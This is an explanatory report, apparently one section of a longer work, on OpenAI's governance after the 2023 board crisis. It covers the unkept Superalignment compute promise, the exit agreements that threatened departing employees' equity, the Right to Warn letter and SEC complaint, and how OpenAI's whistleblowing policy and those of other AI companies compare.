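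In recorded testimony, Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She too had wanted him back in November 2023. On the stand, Altman called himself honest and trustworthy, spoke of "misunderstandings" and criticised how the board had handled his removal. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

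The witnesses testified under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge them, so their testimony is better evidence than anything the staff had in 2023. But Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, as Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes. On 18 May the jury found for OpenAI because Musk had sued too late, and did not decide whether Altman had lied to his directors.

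### Whether staff were right

Staff had good grounds for demanding reasons. The directors had set off a crisis at the company with a one-sentence accusation, and their successors' review found that they had not heard Altman's side. If investors cannot outvote directors and employees cannot hold them to account, directors can make serious mistakes unchecked, and having to give reasons is a modest safeguard. Giving reasons would also have helped the board, because people who had joined OpenAI for its mission might have accepted a decision that hurt the company if they had seen two or three well-documented examples of the conduct behind the accusation.

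The directors may have had a reason for staying silent that staff could not see. Some of their evidence came from senior executives who still worked at the company, and Murati was running it. Releasing screenshots of private messages would have revealed who had complained. Even so, the board could have promised an independent review with a deadline and told staff what kind of conduct it would cover.

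The case against the staff concerns their second demand. OpenAI's directors held no shares so that they could overrule a popular and commercially successful chief executive. Employees who had not seen the evidence against Altman forced most of the board out before anyone had examined it, and Altman, who was accused of misleading the old board, returned to work under a mostly new one. Any director who thinks of dismissing him now has to consider whether the staff would leave with him.

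The evidence now public justifies the staff's demand for reasons, but not their demand that the board resign immediately. They could have backed Shear's investigation and asked for Altman to stay away until it was complete. OpenAI might not have survived several months of that while Microsoft was offering its staff jobs, and Sutskever evidently feared it would not.

The crisis had also begun with employees, when Sutskever and Murati took their complaints about the chief executive to the directors, who acted on them. Both were among the most senior people in the company, and Sutskever sat on the board. A junior researcher with the same complaints would have had a much harder time reaching the directors.

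### Where an OpenAI employee can turn now

OpenAI later planned to end the nonprofit's control of the company. In 2025 a group that included former employees asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block this, arguing in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that the nonprofit's control rights were at stake. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control. When the company completed its restructuring in October 2025, Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit remained in control. The nonprofit is now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company beneath it is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation like Anthropic.

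| Body | Who appoints it | What it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation board | The board elects its own new members | Who sits on the company's board; it can replace them at any time |
| OpenAI Group board | The Foundation | Oversight of the company and its executives |
| Safety and Security Committee | The Foundation board, from its own members | Safety and security practices across OpenAI, including whether to release a model |
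| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's management | Recommendations on risks and safeguards |
| Mission Advisory Council | Not stated publicly | Not stated publicly |

An employee unhappy with the company's board cannot get a very different hearing from the Foundation's board, because mostly the same people sit on both. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists eleven Foundation directors, including Altman. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the Foundation's directors were also to sit on the company's board. The company promised that a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board within a year, but in early November 2026, after the year had passed, it still described this as a future change. D'Angelo is the only director left from the board that dismissed Altman.

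The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the Safety and Security Committee and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. Fortune (2025) reported that California and Delaware made his oversight a key part of the agreements that allowed the restructuring. This gives the committee some backing from outside OpenAI, which the 2023 board lacked. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee makes the final decision on releasing new models. A researcher with doubts about a test could therefore ask it to delay a launch, a much smaller step than asking directors to dismiss the chief executive.

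The committee also gained a member with technical expertise when Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, according to the OpenAI Foundation. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He wants outsiders to judge the company by behaviour they can verify. So far the committee has given them little evidence to judge by. When Christiano joined, Kolter had made no public comment on that summer's security incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a journalist's question about his views.

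The Safety Advisory Group is closer to the daily work but has less power. It consists of OpenAI staff, and in 2025 the company said it had brought all its safety governance under the group. Under the framework OpenAI published that year, the group reviews evidence about a model's dangerous abilities and makes a recommendation, but the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his delegate decides. Altman can therefore overrule an employee who disagrees with him about a risk, even if the employee has persuaded every member of the group.

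The Mission Advisory Council is harder to assess because *Our structure* does not mention it. Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed their October 2026 letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the council, the committee and the advisory group, and described all three as responsible for overseeing safety.

Staff have ways to reach some of these people. The board set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, when it closed the WilmerHale review. That year OpenAI also said it held regular question-and-answer sessions with the board and office hours with leadership, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. These are improvements on 2023, when most staff first heard from a director after the decision was made, but neither announcement promised employees a reply.

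## OpenAI, 2024: a compute promise, exit agreements and the Right to Warn letter

In July 2023, four months before the board crisis, OpenAI publicly promised computing power to one of its research teams, whose members could check for themselves whether they received it. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned, and several people close to the team were saying that OpenAI had never kept the promise. A reporter had also discovered that former employees rarely criticised OpenAI in public because of their exit agreements.

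### The 20% promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment. Its goal was to work out within four years how people could keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort over the four years. Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips, that companies use to train and run AI models. Leike later called the promise "a pretty effective retention tool".

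The promise covered 20% of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 50,000 chips (an invented figure), the team's share would be 10,000, which would be only 2% of the total if the company owned 500,000 chips three years later. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team said nobody ever told it whether to expect 20% in each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. OpenAI could therefore tell a researcher who complained in 2024 that it still had until 2027.

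Kahn spoke to about half a dozen people who knew the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20%. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could apply for more between reviews, but leadership routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Neither responded to Kahn. Four people who worked on or closely with the team later put its share at between 1% and 2% of the company's compute.

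Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after the board crisis of November 2023, when Sutskever, the only team member with enough standing to argue for its compute, stopped taking part in its work. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the board crisis cannot explain the shortage.

According to one later account, Leike also took his complaint up to Murati, who told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. If so, he got a candid answer that contradicted what OpenAI had told the public and the researchers it was trying to hire, but he had no way to make the company act on it.

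His resignation message in May 2024 was just "I resigned". On 17 May he explained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Greg Brockman, by then the company's president, thanked him publicly and described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. Kahn quotes nothing from them about the 20%. The company disbanded the team and moved its remaining 25 or so members to other work.

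That summer five US senators asked Altman whether OpenAI would honour the commitment. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that it would, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He added that the company had always meant the compute for safety work across OpenAI, "not just to a specific team".

The 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, since OpenAI wrote that it expected "many teams to contribute". But OpenAI promised the compute for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT. The promise is much easier to keep if product safety counts towards the 20%. Kwon did not say how much compute the company had used for either kind of work, so the senators and most of OpenAI's staff still could not check whether it was keeping the promise.

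### What a departing employee had to sign

Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their vested equity or both. Vested equity is a stake in the company that an employee has earned by working there long enough. OpenAI's staff often expected to receive most of their pay in equity. Because the company was private, they could not sell their equity on a stock exchange and had to wait for a tender offer, an occasional sale that the company organised.

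The reason for their fear became public on the day Leike posted his criticism. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, reported that people leaving OpenAI had to promise never to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Five days later Vox published some of the papers. The procedure went roughly like this:

1. OpenAI sent the leaver a set of termination documents, including a separation letter, a general release (an agreement to give up legal claims against the company) and non-disparagement and secrecy terms.
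2. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. The separation letter also set a 60-day limit for signing a release, after which the leaver would lose any vested units.
3. A leaver who signed could not criticise OpenAI for the rest of his or her life, or even acknowledge that the agreement existed.
4. In exchange, the leaver kept the vested equity. OpenAI offered nothing new for the promise of silence.
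5. If a leaver refused to sign, or signed and later broke the terms, the company could cancel the equity.

One former employee declined to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him different papers. It no longer threatened to cancel his units, but warned that if he didn't sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", which meant he would keep the units but might never be able to sell them.

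A hypothetical case illustrates the pressure this created. An engineer earning $300,000 a year leaves on 1 March with 10,000 vested units, worth $2 million at the last tender offer's price of $200 each. The papers arrive that day, so she has until 8 March to find a lawyer and decide whether to sign. If the 60 days run from her departure, she could lose the units after 30 April.

Under the later version of the papers, the engineer keeps all 10,000 units. At the next tender offer, in September, a colleague who left on the same day with the same number of units, but signed, sells them at $250 each for $2.5 million. The engineer, who didn't sign, receives nothing and can't know when she will get another chance to sell.

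Even if she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that OpenAI would take all her equity, refusing to sign costs her an expected $200,000, or two thirds of a year's salary. Staying free to criticise the company earns her no money, so most people in her position would sign. OpenAI therefore never has to carry out the threat, and can truthfully say that it has never taken anyone's equity.

When one former employee asked for two more weeks, an OpenAI representative warned by email that not signing "could impact your equity" and added, "we're just doing things by the book". Vox consulted four specialists in employment and labour law. One of them, the California lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

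A court might well have refused to enforce the terms. A forum post, *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, argues from general contract law that one side cannot normally add surprising new terms without giving something in return, and that letting people keep what they already own gives them nothing. Its author had not seen the contracts and asked California lawyers to check the reasoning. Even if the argument was right, an employee with seven days to decide would have had to risk perhaps millions of dollars on it.

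### What Altman said he knew

On 18 May, the day after Piper's article, Altman confirmed that the exit papers had contained a provision about cancelling equity. He wrote that OpenAI had never used it and that he was embarrassed, adding, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Kwon, who also took the blame, told staff in a message that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

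The papers that Vox published on 22 May complicated both accounts. The incorporation documents of the holding company for OpenAI's equity, dated 10 April 2023, gave the company several powers over former employees:

- to cancel the vested equity of anyone who did not sign a general release within 60 days
- to reduce to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, at its "sole and absolute discretion"
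- to choose which employees could sell in a tender offer

All three signatures on the signature page were Altman's. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then the vice president in charge of personnel, signed the separation letter that contained the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed the non-disparagement agreement.

Gizmodo concluded that the documents suggested Altman did know about the clauses, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Chief executives sign long legal documents that lawyers have prepared, and Altman quite possibly never read the clauses. It is harder to believe that the leadership as a whole didn't know, because Kwon had signed a one-sentence version of the threat in plain English and personnel staff were repeating it in emails. When Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge, Kwon replied that the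 company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

Sources inside OpenAI told Vox that the first article had caused a "firestorm" among the staff. Altman first invited former employees who were worried about their agreements to contact him. This was a weak remedy, because anyone who wanted permission to criticise the company would have had to ask its chief executive. By 22 May, OpenAI had told staff that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the old ones, and it had begun contacting those people itself. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee.

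The company was less clear about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell "at the same price regardless of where they work". That covers people who join a competitor, but it doesn't tell the engineer in the example what happens to people who refuse to sign. The senators later asked whether OpenAI would give up the power to exclude critics from sales, and the company replied that it had never cancelled anyone's equity. NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that the company also repeated its promise not to enforce the old non-disparagement agreements, with the same exception.

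Staff had learned very little of this by asking. The Superalignment researchers knew that leadership kept refusing their requests, but not how it was counting the 20%. When departing employees asked for more time, OpenAI gave them a deadline. Kwon's claim that his team had noticed the clause a month earlier suggests that somebody inside had raised it, and Altman said the company was already changing its exit paperwork when the story broke. But OpenAI explained the clause to its staff only after the press had published it, and outsiders know what Kwon told staff because somebody leaked his message. Reporters learned of Altman's signatures from documents that former employees gave them.

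### The Right to Warn letter

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which came out on 4 June 2024. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity or other earned benefits.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
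3. It will support open criticism and let staff take their concerns to the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The first principle covers both versions of the exit papers, since cancelling an earned benefit and excluding someone from share sales both hinder it. The second requires a way for staff to verify that the company could not identify them, so a hotline with a promise of discretion would not be enough. Even then, the content of a complaint about one test might identify its author in a team of 25.

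Eleven of the signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. All four current employees signed anonymously, as did two of the former ones. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. The leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

A week earlier, OpenAI had set up its Safety and Security Committee, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*. The signatories did not think special governance arrangements like this were enough, because AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight.

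The signatories did not accuse any company of hiding a particular danger. Daniel Kokotajlo was blunter in an interview quoted in Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, describing OpenAI as "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. But readers of the letter could not judge whether there were undisclosed problems or how serious they were. The signatories would answer that this was their complaint, since confidentiality agreements stopped them from giving specifics.

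Companies had reason to object to the fourth principle, which would stop them from punishing people for publishing confidential information. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies have lobbied against laws with whistleblower protections, arguing that such laws could expose trade secrets. An employee who lost an argument about a launch might also publish the internal debate and call it a warning. Colleagues might then stop writing down their doubts, which would make safety problems harder to find.

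The signatories had anticipated much of this. They excluded trade secrets from the third principle, and in the fourth they accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They also agreed that once a company had an adequate anonymous process, staff should use it first. Until then, they wanted people to remain free to report concerns publicly.

This gives a company good reason to build an adequate channel, since it then gets the first chance to respond. The letter leaves open who decides whether a process is adequate or has failed. If the employee decides, the company has little protection against someone who simply dislikes the outcome, but if the company decides, the fourth principle would do little to protect employees. An independent organisation like the one the signatories proposed could decide, if both sides trusted it and it could see the evidence.

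### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

The letter asked companies for voluntary commitments. The same month, unnamed OpenAI whistleblowers filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that federal law already prohibited some of the company's agreements.

The Washington Post (2024) broke the story on 13 July, after obtaining a seven-page letter about the complaint that the whistleblowers had sent to the SEC's chairman. They had also sent a copy to Congress, and the Post got it from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. The letter contained three main allegations about OpenAI's employment, severance and confidentiality agreements:

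- Staff had to give up their right to federal whistleblower awards.
- They needed the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities.
- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.

Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* identifies the main rule involved as SEC Rule 21F-17, part of the whistleblower programme that Congress created in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The rule forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. A company can therefore break the rule without suing anybody. OpenAI defended its equity clauses by saying it had never used them, but that defence would not work here if the wording of its agreements was enough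 to keep people from reporting. The waiver of awards also matters because the SEC can pay informants 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases, which might make up for some of the equity they put at risk.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the whistleblowers' law firm, called OpenAI's contracts illegal and said they kept employees from raising AI safety concerns with federal regulators. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, told the Washington Post that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers. That change applied to departing employees, but the complaint also covered agreements that bound current staff.

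The rule protects reports about securities law, which seriously limits its use to anyone worried about AI safety. The day before the complaint became public, the Post had reported that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to meet a May launch date, despite employees' concerns that the company had failed to follow its own safety testing protocol. OpenAI said it "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Because hurrying a safety test is not in itself a securities violation, an employee who wanted to tell the SEC about the testing would have had to argue that the company had misled investors about it.

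The whistleblowers asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every agreement with a non-disclosure clause, tell past and current staff about their right to report anonymously, and pay a fine for each improper agreement. Fines might have little effect. Chris Baker, a San Francisco lawyer who won a $27 million settlement for Google employees over similar restrictions, told the Post that employers had learned leaks can cost them far more than lawsuits. A company that believes this may keep an unlawful clause because it discourages people from talking.

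In a letter dated 1 August, Grassley (2024) asked Altman to provide, by 15 August, copies of any revised agreements, the basis and outcome of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023, and the number of times employees had asked permission to disclose information to federal authorities, with the company's decision in each case. The last request was the most useful because any refusals would show that OpenAI had used the consent rule. If nobody had asked, that could mean either that staff had nothing to report or that the rule had deterred them from asking, and Congress would have had to question the staff to find out which.

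Stephen Kohn, one of the whistleblowers' lawyers, said the SEC had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. In a 2026 retrospective, The Information mentioned the request to the SEC and the end of the exit policy, but no finding or penalty. The SEC generally keeps its investigations confidential unless it brings a case, so OpenAI's staff may never learn whether the SEC looked into their contracts. According to Transformer, OpenAI insisted that it had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, and it published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024.

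## OpenAI's policy on raising concerns, and how outsiders rate such policies

In October 2024, five months after the press exposed its exit agreements, OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal rules for reporting problems, the three-page *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024). On 12 January 2026, the company replaced it with a 13-page version, the *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which gives employees who are worried about safety more options. An employee still has a stronger claim to a reply if she accuses a colleague of misconduct than if she thinks the company is making a dangerous decision.

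### The two versions side by side

In the 2024 policy, OpenAI promised a "fair, accurate, and timely" investigation of alleged misconduct, meaning breaches of the law, regulations or the employee handbook. Complaints about strategic priorities, the product roadmap, launches and the company's general direction went instead to the teams responsible for those subjects. An employee who thought a launch was reckless could therefore expect her complaint to go to the people in charge of launches. OpenAI also warned that "not every complaint may be resolved to the employee's satisfaction".

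In 2026 OpenAI replaced this category with the AI Safety Concern, which covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's products, models or services could harm customers, third parties or society. A concern qualifies even if nobody has broken a rule, so the definition is about as broad as the one William Saunders proposed for risk-related concerns.

| | October 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety subjects | Breaches of law or company policy | Any good-faith worry about harm from OpenAI's technology, as well as breaches |
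| Dispute over the safety of a launch | Goes to the responsible team | Compliance reviews it with experts and may escalate it |
| Dispute over strategy, unrelated to safety | Goes to the responsible team | No formal route |
| First reply | No deadline | Two business days, for misconduct |
| Later feedback | At OpenAI's discretion, to people who gave their names | For misconduct, an update within 30 days; for safety, notice that the review has ended |
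| Board committees that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Audit Committee; Safety and Security Committee |

The policy has no route for raising concerns about strategy, which affects people who doubt what leadership tells the public. Suppose a team in 2026 received a tenth of the computing power the company had publicly promised it, much as the Superalignment researchers said happened to them. Its members could report this as a safety concern if they argued that the shortage left a model without enough safeguards. But if they complained only that the public promise was false, they would have to show that someone had broken a law or a company policy.

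OpenAI's own survey answers point to the same gap. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asks AI companies which concerns their whistleblowing policies explicitly cover. One option is misleading communications about AI capabilities, or differences between public claims and internal practices. According to the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic and Meta ticked this option and OpenAI did not. OpenAI had also left it blank in the institute's previous survey, in late 2025, when Google DeepMind ticked it.

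### From report to outcome

The 2026 policy covers employees, interns, agents, contractors and anyone else who provides services to OpenAI. Contractors should normally go to their own employer first if the problem doesn't involve OpenAI staff. Outside the European Union, the policy does not mention former employees, and OpenAI did not include them when the institute asked whom it protects from retaliation.

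Someone who suspects misconduct can go to a manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, the security investigators or the Integrity Line, a service that takes anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI (2026) says the line has existed since April 2024. OpenAI prefers that staff raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion during research and launches, because the people involved know the context. But staff can take these concerns to Compliance or the Integrity Line at any time, including when they feel uncomfortable raising them with their own team.

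OpenAI says that it cannot access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter, and that Compliance can send the person questions through the reporting line. Its 2024 policy forbade staff to try to find out who had made an anonymous report, but the 2026 version contains no such ban.

Before OpenAI assigns a misconduct report, it checks for conflicts of interest. It doesn't explain what counts as a conflict, or who takes over when the complaint concerns the chief executive or the Compliance team. One of its own teams, usually Compliance, Employee Relations or Security, then investigates and discusses the findings with HR and others who need to know. The investigator reports to "the appropriate manager" to settle the outcome and any discipline.

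OpenAI may notify the board's Audit Committee if an allegation is serious enough. It told the institute that staff can also report to a director or a board committee, but the policy does not list either option, so an employee who had read only the policy would not know about them.

The ban on retaliation extends to subtle punishments such as isolating someone. OpenAI excludes "honest feedback or performance management" from the ban, as any employer would have to, but a manager can still punish a critic through a bad performance review. The employee then has to show that the review was meant as punishment. People who retaliate face discipline, up to dismissal. In its answers to the institute, OpenAI did not tick the option for remedies for the victim, such as reinstatement or compensation.

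Staff may report to a regulator, law enforcement or Congress without telling OpenAI first, which addresses one of the allegations in the 2024 complaint to the SEC. But OpenAI counts media leaks as misconduct. It also counts removing documents from its IT system as misconduct, unless the law protects the removal. An employee who copies test logs to support a report could therefore be investigated, perhaps by the same security team that receives her report.

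### A falsified test and an early launch

Two invented cases show how much depends on the category. On Monday 2 November, an engineer reports through the Integrity Line that a colleague changed the results of a safety test so that a model appeared to pass. This is misconduct if it is an intentional violation of OpenAI's safety policies. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report by Wednesday 4 November.
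2. It checks for conflicts of interest and gives the case to one of its investigation teams.
3. The investigator collects the test logs, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or a policy.
4. The investigator and the appropriate manager agree on the outcome.
5. The engineer receives an update by 2 December, unless there are extenuating circumstances, and later hears the outcome in as much detail as privacy and legal obligations allow.

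The update could be only that the inquiry is continuing. Still, she can complain if she has heard nothing by the deadline, whereas the 2024 policy set no deadline.

On the same Monday, another engineer reports that a model due out on 16 November needs one more month of testing. Nobody has lied or hidden anything. She has already argued her case in the launch meetings and lost, so she goes to Compliance.

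Under the policy, Compliance and subject-matter experts review her concern to establish whether the right people are making the decision on the basis of "sufficient information". They do not have to decide whether the launch is safe. If the executives in charge read her objections and overruled her, Compliance can conclude that this was a business or policy decision with appropriate involvement, and stop there. Or it can escalate the matter to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI adds that this process is not "a formal investigation", and that some concerns may not be resolved to the employee's "complete satisfaction".

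The two-day and 30-day deadlines appear only in the part of the policy on misconduct. Compliance could still be reviewing the second engineer's concern when the model goes on sale. Compliance will tell her when the review is over, but OpenAI doesn't promise to give her the reasons. In the institute's survey, OpenAI said it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. It didn't separate the two kinds of concern, and the institute gave it full marks for both deadlines.

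Treating the engineers differently is defensible, because competent people disagree about how much testing is enough and a compliance officer is unlikely to judge that better than the researchers. Reviewing the procedure can still catch a serious failure, such as executives approving a launch without seeing the worst results. OpenAI asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether it was "made with good intent, grounded in sound reasoning, and informed by meaningful debate". If it was, disagreement alone does not mean something went wrong.

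An engineer who was not in the room when executives decided can't tell whether they had good intentions or debated properly, and she is asking partly to find out. It would take OpenAI little effort to give her a short written answer before the launch with the main reason for going ahead, and she would then have something to check.

The policy also gives the second engineer a reason to make a harsher accusation. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for testing and managing severe risks, as an example of an AI Safety Concern, but it lists intentional violations of its safety policies as misconduct. To get an investigation with deadlines, she would do better to allege that somebody deliberately broke the framework by cutting the testing short. She may not know whether the breach was deliberate, and her colleagues will like her much less for making the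 accusation.

### What AIWI asked for and what it got

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit run by Karl Koch and Maximilian Nebl, reviewed the 2024 policy and sent its findings to OpenAI. It worked with outside specialists, including the convenor of the international standard on internal whistleblowing systems. OpenAI replied that it was already revising the policy, so the changes cannot all be credited to AIWI.

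AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) identifies seven priority problems in the 2024 version, starting with the legal team's control of the system. Company lawyers have to act in the company's interest, so if a report suggests that the company broke the law, they have to think about limiting its liability, which may conflict with giving the reporter a full answer. They may also be able to claim attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications between lawyers and clients out of court. An employee who later sued for retaliation might then be unable to see what the company found when it investigated her report.

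AIWI counts eight of its 13 recommendations as significantly or partly addressed, including three of the five it called critical. OpenAI moved the central role from Legal to Compliance, made AI safety a separate category and introduced deadlines. AIWI called the result the most comprehensive whistleblowing policy of any frontier developer. In its preliminary assessment, AIWI credits the deadlines but doesn't mention that they apply only to misconduct.

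Several gaps remained:

- An employee who disagrees with an outcome has no appeal and no direct route to the Safety and Security Committee.
- OpenAI sets out no separate procedure for complaints about senior leaders.
- It does not state that its promises against retaliation are legally binding.
- It gives no assurance that it won't claim privilege over its discussions of a report.
- Only the appendix for the European Union requires a reporter's consent before OpenAI reveals her identity.
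- It commits to no figures, for staff or the public, on how well the system works.

California law adds duties, such as monthly updates on certain reports, that AIWI could not find in the policy.

It is also unclear how independent Compliance is from Legal. OpenAI says Compliance, Legal, Employee Relations and Security all handle reports of possible violations. AIWI could not tell whether the experts who review safety concerns come from inside the company. OpenAI's survey answers suggest they do, because the only source of technical expertise it selected was consulting internal AI experts in confidence. When a large launch involves many of a company's senior researchers, it may be hard to find an internal expert who had no part in the decision.

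Whether the policy is legally binding matters because most staff work at will. As AIWI explains, an internal policy generally gives employees no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not disclaim them. If OpenAI punished an employee in breach of its own policy and no statute covered her report, she might have no legal claim.

AIWI therefore advises people with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before they use an internal channel. It cites the Supreme Court's ruling in *Digital Realty*, under which the Dodd-Frank Act's ban on retaliation does not protect people who report only inside the company. It also cites research by Kohn and others showing that internal whistleblowers account for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws.

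That percentage is weaker evidence than it looks. If nearly everyone reports internally first, nearly everyone who suffers retaliation will have reported internally, even if doing so is no more dangerous than going to a regulator. AIWI's campaign page, *AI Companies*, cites a 2021 SEC report in which three quarters of award recipients had first tried to resolve the matter internally. A fair comparison would need the number of people who reported each way and the share of each group who suffered retaliation.

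AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, and its leaders have openly criticized OpenAI. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that OpenAI's dismissals that October exposed the dangers of self-policing. This criticism makes AIWI's praise for the 2026 policy more persuasive.

### Publishing a policy, writing a good one and using it

In July 2025 AIWI and more than 30 scholars and organisations called on AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. The announcement, *Call on AI Companies*, named OpenAI as the only one that had already done so. On its campaign page, AIWI rates six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and the French developer Mistral) and asks each to publish first its policy and then evidence of how its system performs.

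AIWI argues that reporting procedures contain no trade secrets, and that employees and job applicants can't judge rules they aren't able to read. It also cites a 2024 study of about 70 Dutch companies, 54% of which published statistics on whistleblowing cases. The Information reported that at least one AI company, which it did not name, sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over the campaign.

Companies might be somewhat reluctant to publish their policies because their lawyers worry that a published policy could be cited in court as a promise. That possibility is also a reason for employees to want publication.

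By mid-2026, the six companies stood as follows. The quality scores are out of 10 and come from the Future of Life Institute, based on evidence up to 3 June.

| Company | Can outsiders read the policy? | Quality score | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | None |
| Anthropic | In part: the policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy is public, the general one is internal | 5.7 | None |
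| Google DeepMind | No; Google's public code of conduct describes some channels | 5.6 | None |
| Meta | No; its code of conduct contains a summary | 4.7 | None |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | None |
| Mistral | No; it states that it has a policy and an anonymous channel | 0.5 | None |

Anthropic is the only one of the six companies whose position on publication has clearly changed. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had no public policy. The institute now counts Anthropic's policy as public, but AIWI still answers "no" on whether it is, probably because Anthropic keeps its general policy internal.

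The institute scores each company on 29 items in five groups: channels, protections, investigations, governance of the system and provisions specific to AI. It gives zero for any item on which it finds no information, so Mistral's 0.5 may reflect secrecy more than bad rules. Google DeepMind has no public policy but scored 5.6, largely because of what it told the institute in a survey.

Small differences between the top three mean very little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI zero for anonymous two-way communication, although OpenAI's policy describes such a system. Full marks on that item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google's.

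OpenAI scored 2 on whether staff can safely report deception of evaluators, regulators or the public, while Anthropic, Google and Meta each scored 10. OpenAI did best on deadlines, where Anthropic scored zero. All six companies scored zero on measuring how well their systems work and on monitoring for retaliation for a year after an investigation.

A good score is weak evidence of how a company treats its critics. Meta's 4.7 is respectable for the industry, but the institute recommends that the company bring its culture into line with its policy. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Meta says she violated a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

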